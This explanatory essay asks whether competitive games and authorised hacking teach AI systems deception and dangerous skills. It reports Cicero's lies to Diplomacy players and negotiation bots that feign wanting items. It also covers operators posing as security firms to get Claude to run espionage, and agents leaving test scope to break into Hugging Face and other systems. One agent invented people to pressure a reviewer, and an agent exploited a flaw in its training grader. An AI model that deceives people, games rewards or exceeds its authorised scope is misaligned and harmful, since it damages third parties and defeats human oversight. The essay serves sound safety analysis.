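In the first test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about the size of Pluribus's advantage. They also depend on a technique for reducing luck in the scores, which Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*,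 say cuts the variance about ninefold. Pluribus's steady results suggest that the professionals in the first test didn't find a weakness, though they knew which player was the program and could study its habits.

But the first test left out collusion, one of the main dangers of having several opponents. Poker forbids it, and Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to do it, so Pluribus never faced five people working together.

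Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days on one server, using 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Libratus's strategies took around 15 million core hours, over a thousand times as many. Much of the reduction came from searching only part of the way ahead during play, whereas Libratus searched to the end of the hand. Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that Pluribus was poker's "final milestone" and that he would now look beyond the game.

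Sandholm had already founded companies to apply the methods elsewhere. One of them, Strategy Robot, licensed strategic-reasoning technology from his laboratory for defence and intelligence work, but not the poker-specific code written with Facebook. As with AlphaZero, the learning method carries over to other contests better than the finished program does. But someone first has to specify what each side can do and see, and what every outcome is worth. A language model can attempt a contest without such a specification, although unfamiliar payoffs can lead it to make mistakes.

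## Did Cicero learn to deceive people?

Poker programs can mislead people through bets alone, but Diplomacy players lie to each other in plain English, often to people whose help they will need next turn. Each of the seven players runs a European power from 1901 onwards and competes for 34 regions called supply centres. Anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Every turn starts with private one-to-one talks. Then all the players submit orders for their armies and fleets, which take effect simultaneously.

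Attacks between equal forces usually end in a standoff, so players need support from other players' units to make progress. But no promise is binding. A player can agree to a joint attack, wait for the ally's armies to leave home, and then invade the ally.

Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy, sent people false statements and broke promises to them. But Meta never rewarded it for fooling anyone with words, and the best measurements suggest that it won mainly by choosing good moves.

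### How Cicero chooses its moves and messages

Pure self-play doesn't work well for Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that an earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of the game but did badly with several human players, because it had learned habits that its potential allies didn't share. Programs that learn to talk only by talking to each other also tend to develop a private language. So Meta started from 125,261 games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of them included conversations, totaling almost 13 million messages.

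Cicero works in four steps:

1. It predicts what everyone will do. A model trained on the human games takes in the board and Cicero's conversations, and estimates how likely a person in each seat would be to give each set of orders.
2. It plans. It adjusts those predictions for what would benefit each player, and then picks its own orders.
3. It writes messages. A language model receives the orders that Cicero plans to give, along with orders that it would like the other player to give, and turns them into English. Meta calls this pair of plans an "intent".
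4. It filters the messages, and throws away drafts that look like nonsense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

Cicero reconsiders its plan every time it sends or receives a message and submits its latest orders at the end of the turn.

The planning step needs a compromise. People don't always play the best move, so a program that assumes they will is going to predict them badly. But a program that only imitates past players will miss the moment when a betrayal becomes too tempting. Cicero's rule makes the probability of an action a proportional to

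τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would take action a, given the board and the conversation. Q(a) is how much the action is worth to the player, given what the other players will probably do, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits.

Suppose an ally can stay loyal or betray their partner, people in this position betray 20% of the time, and betrayal is worth 1 more than loyalty. With λ = 0.5, betrayal gets a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and loyalty gets 0.8, so the predicted chance of betrayal is 1.48/2.28, or about 65%. With λ = 2, betrayal's weight is 0.2 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.33, and the chance falls to about 29%. Each player's best move depends on the other players' moves, so Cicero repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

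The real numbers are much smaller, because Cicero measures value as a share of the game's total score, which is 1. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, list six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3. Cicero treats each player as equally likely to have any of the six. Take the same ally, and let betrayal be worth an extra 0.01. At λ = 0.3 the predicted chance of betrayal stays near 20%, while at λ = 0.001 it is almost certain. The average over all six is about 49%. (Cicero also adjusts λ to the state of the game, which this example ignores.)

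Cicero chooses its own orders by taking the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ fixed at 0.003, rather than drawing at random from these probabilities. In the example, it would betray its ally whenever doing so raised its expected value by more than 0.003 × log(0.8/0.2), or about 0.004. Even if only one person in a hundred would betray an ally there, an expected gain of about 0.014 would be enough. The log τ(a) term, which favors moves that people are likely to make, therefore does very little to prevent a profitable betrayal. The value estimates come from a model that takes the board and recent orders as input but none of the conversation, so a broken promise affects them only through what shows up in the orders.

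People's messages can still change Cicero's plans. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, proposes ending a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls its own fleet back. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to move its armies away from the coast, Cicero withdraws the fleet and leaves the armies where they are. Cicero gives little weight to proposals that would leave it worse off, but it has no mechanism for detecting lies.

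Cicero's requests also serve its own interests, because it asks for the orders that would help it most among those the other player might plausibly give. When the choice of words seems to matter, the last filter has Cicero draft eight messages, estimate how each would change what the recipient does, and discard the three that would leave Cicero worst off. The filter for contradictions also depends on how a message will come across, since it rejects drafts that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, but only the last filter selects messages by whether their effect on the recipient benefits Cicero. Meta set this last filter to apply about 15% of the time.

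### Cicero against people who didn't know

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so an average player gets about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

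Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta chose not to announce Cicero in particular games. According to Brown and colleagues, this was because some players in earlier experiments without conversation had tried to work out which player was the program so that they could attack it. One player in the league mentioned a suspicion that Cicero was a program in a chat after a game. Meta told everyone at the end of the experiment.

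So Meta's decision left 82 people mistaken about whom they were dealing with. Whether Cicero misled them about the game is a separate question that can't be answered from the league scores.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's conversation as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The press repeated this idea in articles such as Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*. A year later, *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) called Cicero "an expert liar".

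Meta's claim rests on how it trained Cicero to write messages. Diplomacy players who are about to attack Belgium often say they won't. If Meta had trained the language model on players' messages paired with their actual orders, the model would have learned to associate attacking Belgium with denying it. So Meta trained a separate model to predict which orders a message implied, and used those predictions as labels. A promise to leave Belgium alone then got the label "leave Belgium alone", even if the player went on to attack.

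To keep the labelling model from learning from lies, Meta scored each turn in that model's training data by how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% with the highest scores. Meta did not filter the data this way for the language model that wrote Cicero's messages, so that model still learned from people's lies, with labels that made the lies look sincere.

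During play, the language model received the orders that Cicero planned to give. Expert players judged its unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% of them consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version given neither the plan nor the board state. "Largely honest" is a fair summary of those numbers if honesty means saying what one currently plans to do.

Park and colleagues define deception more broadly. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals of its own. They also point out that to commit honestly, a player has to mean the commitment when making it and then keep it. They found both insincere and broken commitments in Meta's game transcripts.

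The broken agreements are easier to explain. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and when the human player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it. Cicero need not have been lying when it sent any of these messages. It revises its plan after every message, so it can sincerely agree to something and drop it two minutes later.

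But Cicero was not required to tell the ally that the plan had changed. Its last filter, which Meta added to stop it from revealing its plans to adversaries, would tend to reject a message that warned the ally. An ally who receives a sincere promise and then no warning ends up as badly misled as one who was lied to.

In the most serious case, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise to England, so it had not simply changed its mind. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception.

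Cicero's design suggests how this could happen in a system with no step for deciding to lie. An intent lists orders for Cicero and the player it is talking to, so it can't express a promise about what Cicero would do if a third player attacked. Meta had considered adding third parties but decided against it. On this point, the language model therefore had little to guide it except its training to imitate people. Its input also included the earlier messages to Germany, and a person who had sent those might well go on to reassure England. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, Cicero copied the lie from human players, and its planner went ahead with the attack because it was worth making.

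The message to England was still false, it contradicted a plan Cicero had already agreed with Germany, and it helped the attack. Park and colleagues are right that Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest failed here. Calling Cicero an "expert" liar is harder to justify from a few striking exchanges.

Park and colleagues' other well-known example looks more like an accident. Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have made the player trust it more. But Brown and colleagues report that the language model often made up details about a personal life because human players chat about theirs. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent this, but the girlfriend reply still got through.

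Meta's team had responded to the general charge before Park and colleagues wrote, in a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022. Posting as MetaAI_Official, they said that Cicero doesn't always follow through because it may change its mind, but that it doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. They added that the best human players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. This reply addresses the broken agreements but not the North Sea case. Meta later told the New York Post that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy, which concerns where the behaviour could spread but doesn't address whether it happened.

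### Did talking help it win?

Transcripts can show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often, or whether deceiving them helped it. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero as the other players. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew that some of their opponents were programs.

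The researchers asked everyone to enter their planned orders before the talks began. If a player then gave an order that wasn't in their original plan but matched a suggestion they had received, the researchers counted this as successful persuasion. They counted a broken commitment when a player committed to a move and didn't make it. Software did the counting by translating messages into a formal notation and comparing them with the orders. People also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming ones they thought were lies.

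| Sender and receiver | Messages containing a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as they broke promises to each other, and it was about half as successful at changing their minds. Both Cicero and the human players tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages. But people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They were poor at detecting lies, catching only five of the 45 messages to each other that the human senders had marked as lies.

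People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts of lies by all the messages people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives roughly 5% and 2%. The relative difference is smaller, but people still seem to have felt freer to lie to a program.

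The figures for broken commitments are rough. In a check on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also checked only commitments about specific moves, so it couldn't detect a false offer of alliance. In one game a human playing Italy deceived Cicero that way and the software didn't flag it. It would probably have missed the North Sea promise too. So Cicero could break fewer promises about specific moves than people do and still sometimes deceive them about which players it supported.

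The persuasion measure was more reliable, with 81% of its detections correct, but people's ability to spot Cicero may have affected the results. Their identification score rose from 0.58 after the first turn of moves to 0.81 at the end of the game, where 1 would be perfect. People may ignore advice they think comes from a program, even if they would have taken it from a person, so Cicero may have been more persuasive in 2022, when nobody was looking for it.

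Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled. Supply centres make a better comparison. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 and people with 1.0. As Turkey, it averaged 6.9 and people 1.1. As Italy, it led by only 4.1 to 3.9, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people do about as well as Cicero with powers whose armies and fleets need careful coordination.

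Another experiment tested whether Cicero's messages help it win. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and four could not. In some games the three used ordinary English, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent messages picked at random from old games. The better of the first two conditions gave players 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gave them 2.8 more. If random messages do nearly as well as real ones, Cicero isn't winning these games through what it says.

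However, all the listeners were Cicero. Brown and colleagues had already found in simulations that talking more to Cicero made almost no difference to the outcome. People are easier to influence, as the table shows, so its messages could still have helped Cicero in Meta's league. Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, told the University of Southern California that Cicero is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make". USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that he thought it struggled to be convincing or duplicitous. The results support him, at least for opponents who know that a program is in the game.

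### What Cicero learned by winning and what it copied

Only part of Cicero learned from winning. Meta ran its reinforcement learning without any conversation, because simulating conversation would have taken an enormous amount of computing. Through self-play, the system learned to evaluate positions and choose good moves, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The language model learned separately, by imitating people's messages, and never received a reward when a message worked, whether or not the message was a lie.

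Cicero reached the top 10% in Diplomacy without being trained to mislead anyone, so the game is weaker support than it seems for the premise that winning takes skills such as misleading opponents. But it played fast games against a mixed field of online players, and Meta thought longer negotiations would be harder for it. Cicero also didn't account for how its messages might affect a relationship over many turns, which is a large part of how skilled human manipulators work.

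Rewarding Cicero for its conversation would not obviously have taught it to manipulate people, either. Brown and colleagues ran simulated games against programs that imitated human players, including how people respond to messages. How well a program did against them depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, rather than on their content. In human games, a lot of friendly chat usually goes with friendly moves, and the imitators had learned that pattern. A system trained against such opponents would probably learn to flood them with pleasantries. To learn to manipulate real people, it would need to train against real people or much better imitations of them.

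Opinions differ on whether deception learned in a game matters outside it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On the Diplomacy AI* thought that Cicero's deception was too narrow to carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy, and compared it to a computer opponent in the game Civilization that rolls a die to decide whether to break a treaty. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, consider deceptive game programs in general and argue, drawing on a review of 18 papers, that methods for building false trust in games are "directly transferable" to fraud and identity theft. They support this with similarities in training methods and objectives, not with an experiment in which a system trained on a game went on to deceive people elsewhere.

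The reader is probably right about Cicero itself, whose planner can only consider Diplomacy orders. Starace and colleagues have a better case about the method. Using a planner to decide what a language model should try to get someone to do isn't specific to board games, and Brown and colleagues themselves warned that people could use this kind of technology to defraud someone of money. Such a fraud would need a planner that modeled the victim's choices as well as Cicero's models the board, which Meta could build from the rules of the game and 125,000 past games.

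More recently, *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used part of Cicero to help players avoid being deceived. It flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using the model of what positions are worth that Cicero learned from winning. When a deception succeeds in Diplomacy, one player usually gains supply centres and the other loses some, so a good estimate of what each side stands to gain or lose can help expose it.

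## Does skill at authorised hacking depend on authorisation?

Cicero could only send messages and move armies around a map. A language model agent that tests a company's security acts on real computers, and much of what it does would be a crime if the company hadn't authorised it.

A *penetration test* is a break-in that a client agrees to and pays for. The testers map the client's network, look for weaknesses, test which ones give access, and see how much further that access reaches. Then they report to the client, who can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them.

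Consent and an agreed scope separate authorised hacking from crime. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had both when they tested a large university's computer science network for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The university consented through a policy that protects people who look for flaws and forbids destructive actions. The scope was 12 sections of the network, with about 8,000 machines, and excluded the systems of the university's suppliers and cloud providers. The rules also banned anything that might cause an outage and any attempt to trick staff.

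Consent and scope do not change the technical skill needed to break into a server, because its faults are the same whether or not the owner has signed a contract. Yudkowsky's comparison with driving red and blue cars is doubtful for some contests, but it fits this one well.

Authorisation can change how defenders and attackers behave. Staff who have agreed to a test may let an attacker carry on when they would normally step in, so the test can overstate what a system could do to a target that hadn't agreed to be tested. The test can also understate this, because testers follow rules that criminals ignore.

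### AI agents against professional testers

Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals to spend up to ten hours looking for flaws in a university's network, and ran AI agents on the same network. An agent's performance depends partly on its *scaffold*, the software that gives a language model tools and instructions and keeps track of its work. Lin and colleagues built a new scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to several helper models at once and can run for many hours.

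Each confirmed flaw earned points for difficulty and for severity. If D is how hard the flaw was to find, E how hard it was to exploit, and W its severity, from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one, the score was

The total is D + E + W if the tester exploited the flaw, and D − 0.2E + W if the tester only confirmed that it existed.

If a critical flaw has a D of 3 and an E of 5, exploiting it earns 16 points and only confirming it earns 10. Ordinary penetration tests favour easy ways in, so this scoring gives more reward than usual to testers who attempt difficult ones.

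| Model and scaffold | Score | Professionals outscored, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Several models in ARTEMIS | 95.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 38.6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent | 23.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent | 19.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 in Incalmo | No findings | 0 |
| GPT-5 in MAPTA | Refused the task | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Refused the task | – |

The best professional scored 111.4 and won because of points for difficulty. ARTEMIS with several models scored higher on severity, 54 points to 44, but 2 of its 11 reports were invalid, while all 13 of the winner's were correct. With so few participants, Lin and colleagues couldn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

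The agents and the people missed different things. Most of the professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS overlooked because it struggled with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS got into an older server that people gave up on when their browsers would not load its page. Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble spotting weaknesses than exploiting them.

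The refusals in the table are weak evidence about the models' ability. GPT-5 refused in MAPTA but outscored half the professionals in ARTEMIS, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused in Claude Code but worked as an ARTEMIS helper without refusing. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolds and their prompts. Tests run only in MAPTA and Claude Code would have shown that the models were unwilling to hack in those scaffolds, but not how well they could do it.

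The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS therefore competed against the earlier work of the people who had set up and patched the network, but nobody was trying to stop it during the test. In that respect, the task was more like proving a theorem than negotiating with a house seller, who adapts to the buyer.

### Simulated networks without defenders

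The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks for agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

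Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With only ten attempts each, the gap between the two versions could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

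The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and it didn't penalise agents for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to beat, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulation had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a way in. In December, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that were not cut short, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.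 GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

A setup error started the models with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, which made the task easier, although they still had no login details. Zero Energy had software that automatically protected its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

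The simulations measure technical skill against fixed or automatic defences. They give very little evidence about whether a model can outwit a person who has noticed the attack. But plenty of real organisations also lack a capable security team. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AI systems' technical skill is also limited even when no defender is involved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate set of challenges, some of which require finding new flaws in real software. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top category.

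### When the permission was a lie

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and persuaded it that it was doing defensive testing. Claude then did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Most of the tools were ordinary penetration-testing tools.

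This is the most direct evidence that the skill doesn't depend on authorisation. The operators only had to convince Claude that the work was legitimate, not teach it a criminal version of security testing.

Good intentions offer limited protection because consent is an agreement between people, and a model may have only the operator's word that it exists. The model will help some criminals if it accepts every claim of permission, but it can't reject them all without becoming useless to honest testers.

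The campaign was less successful than its scale suggests. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins and doesn't say what stopped the other attempts. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. The campaign shows that Claude's technical skill carried over to crime, but not that Claude could defeat organisations determined to keep it out.

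### When agents left the agreed scope

In the espionage campaign, people chose the victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents chose one themselves.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a break-in by AI agents that were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got onto the internet, pooled their discoveries and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one, and took a limited amount of private data.

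Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Being stuck seems to have led the agents to look outside the test environment. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

At least some of the agents understood the limits. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised but decided that finding the solution mattered more. Others recognised what was happening and refused to take part. An agent can therefore understand the limits and still exceed them, so staying in scope is a separate requirement from skill.

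Unlike the university's staff, Hugging Face's staff had not agreed to be attacked. The agents got further into a real company than most people would have expected. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the staff caught and contained the intrusion before they knew who was behind it, and reported it to the police.

Similar cases followed. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during its security tests, after a mistake left a testing environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes both cases.

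AISI had an incident of its own that July, while running 122 attempts at its simulated networks with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 attempts (3%).

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes. Unlike the earlier tests, this pitted the agent against a person. The agent failed because the reviewer was suspicious and refused the code. AISI doesn't find this very reassuring, since in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

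AISI then tested for this behaviour in simulations. In September it reported how often models completed a *supply chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

These percentages depend on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack, because AISI counted an attack as complete only if it worked. Skill doesn't explain the whole increase, though, since AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the other two.

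GPT-6 Astra was more careful than the older models in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking and they never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

### How much do bad test conditions explain?

The testers' mistakes explain part of this behaviour. In some of AISI's July runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve without going out of scope. OpenAI points out that AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but hadn't specified how they were allowed to use the internet.

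But clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. Some July agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. In the September simulations, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on other systems.

The models also had fewer safeguards than usual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's agents were running without many of the protections that its customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its rate of attempts to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI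 had also missed several warning signs.

The hundredfold drop is a good reason not to read 29.2% as a forecast for ordinary use. AISI adds that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed that it was in a simulation. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work, whereas AISI ranked the two models the other way round. Both findings could be right, because how well a model respects limits can depend on the task. A model may be more likely to exceed its limits to succeed at a difficult hacking challenge than to fill in a spreadsheet.

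Better instructions and filters make an agent less likely to attack the wrong target, but they don't remove its knowledge of how to attack. OpenAI plans separately for criminals misusing GPT-6 Astra and for the model acting without authorisation. Filters also depend on the developer's control over the model. Haigh expects open models, which anyone can download, to reach comparable hacking skill during 2027, and their users will be able to turn off the safeguards.

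### Does the skill come from hacking at all?

These cases show that models can use hacking skill without permission, but not that they acquired it by practising authorised hacking. The two models that broke into Zero Energy are general-purpose, and their success may come mostly from skill at programming and at working through long problems.

Lin and colleagues' results support this. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of a set of self-contained hacking puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference they put down to chance. But on the university's network, it scored almost three times as much with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. ARTEMIS helps a model plan, divide up the work and remember what it has already tried, without teaching it anything about security. That help would be useful on any large project.

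A model can practise breaking into systems during tasks that aren't about security. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training. It exploited an unknown flaw in the testing system, copied the original software and received a high reward, which reinforced the break-in.

This is a serious objection to the idea that authorised contests are what make models dangerous, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. None of these tests compared a model trained on authorised hacking with an otherwise identical model that wasn't, so they can't show how much the training adds. A developer who left it out might get a model that is somewhat worse at hacking, but the model would still learn to find out why programs fail, because programming requires that as much as hacking does.

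## What do negotiation and litigation teach about getting the better of people?

Unlike a hacker, a negotiator needs the other side's agreement to gain anything. Suppose someone will sell a bicycle for 60 or more and a buyer will pay up to 100, but neither knows the other's limit. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, so they have 40 to divide. At 80, each gains 20. A buyer who works out the seller's minimum and hides their own limit may pay only 65 and gain 35 of the 40.

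Pushing for 65 is risky because both sides get nothing if the talks fail. If the buyer is sure of a deal at 80, insisting on 65 earns more on average only if the seller gives in more than 20/35 of the time, or about 57%. The buyer can't predict that from the seller's floor alone. Accepting 65 would leave the seller 5 better off, but some sellers would rather have no deal than give in to someone they find greedy. A good negotiator therefore has to predict how hard they can push before the other side leaves.

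### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook made an early attempt to train AI systems to negotiate. They used a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but neither knows how the other values each item, and both score zero without a deal.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, and then improved it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the network bargained against a fixed copy of its original version and was rewarded for the points it scored. Keeping the copy fixed prevented the two from developing a private language. In planning, the network drafted ten messages at each turn, simulated five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

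The improved programs sometimes pretended to want items that were worth nothing to them. In one game, two hats were worth 5 points each to the program and the other items were worth nothing. It first offered the person only the ball and asked for the hats and all four books. When the person refused, it gave up the books as well, and the person accepted. The program got all 10 points and the person got 6. If the person had held out for one of the hats, the program would have scored only 5.

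Nobody designed this tactic. Lewis and colleagues found many examples of it but didn't count them, so it isn't clear how much the pretence added to the programs' scores. The table gives the results against people, who believed they were bargaining with another person.

| Version of the program | Program's average score | Person's average score | Talks that ended in a deal | Program's average score when there was a deal |
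|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The version with both improvements got much more out of each deal than the imitator, but it made so many fewer deals that its overall average was slightly lower. It outscored people only because their scores fell by more than its own. The extra aggression therefore helped it beat the other player but was useless for getting a client a good result.

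Against the imitator, the same version won by 8.3 to 4.2 and made a deal 94.4% of the time. The imitator tended to give in when a program kept repeating the same demand, whereas people often walked away. The program had practised against the imitator, so it learned to push harder than many people would accept.

### What happens when the bargaining is strictly competitive

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the same game with GPT-3.5, and changed how much the players' interests conflicted. Each player's reward was

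X + λY,

where X is the player's own points and Y is the other player's. Setting λ to 0 gives the original game, 1 makes the players partners, and −1 makes the game zero-sum. The model played 500 games against itself, trained on the conversations that had scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds.

In the original game, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, almost entirely because it completed a deal in 76.5% of games after training, up from 13.3% before. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items. It had not learned to bargain better, since among the games that ended in a deal, more training did not go with higher scores.

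The model gained even less from strict competition. It got better at reaching agreements with its own copy, but it didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary games it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. Liao and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted, meaning it learned habits that worked only against itself.

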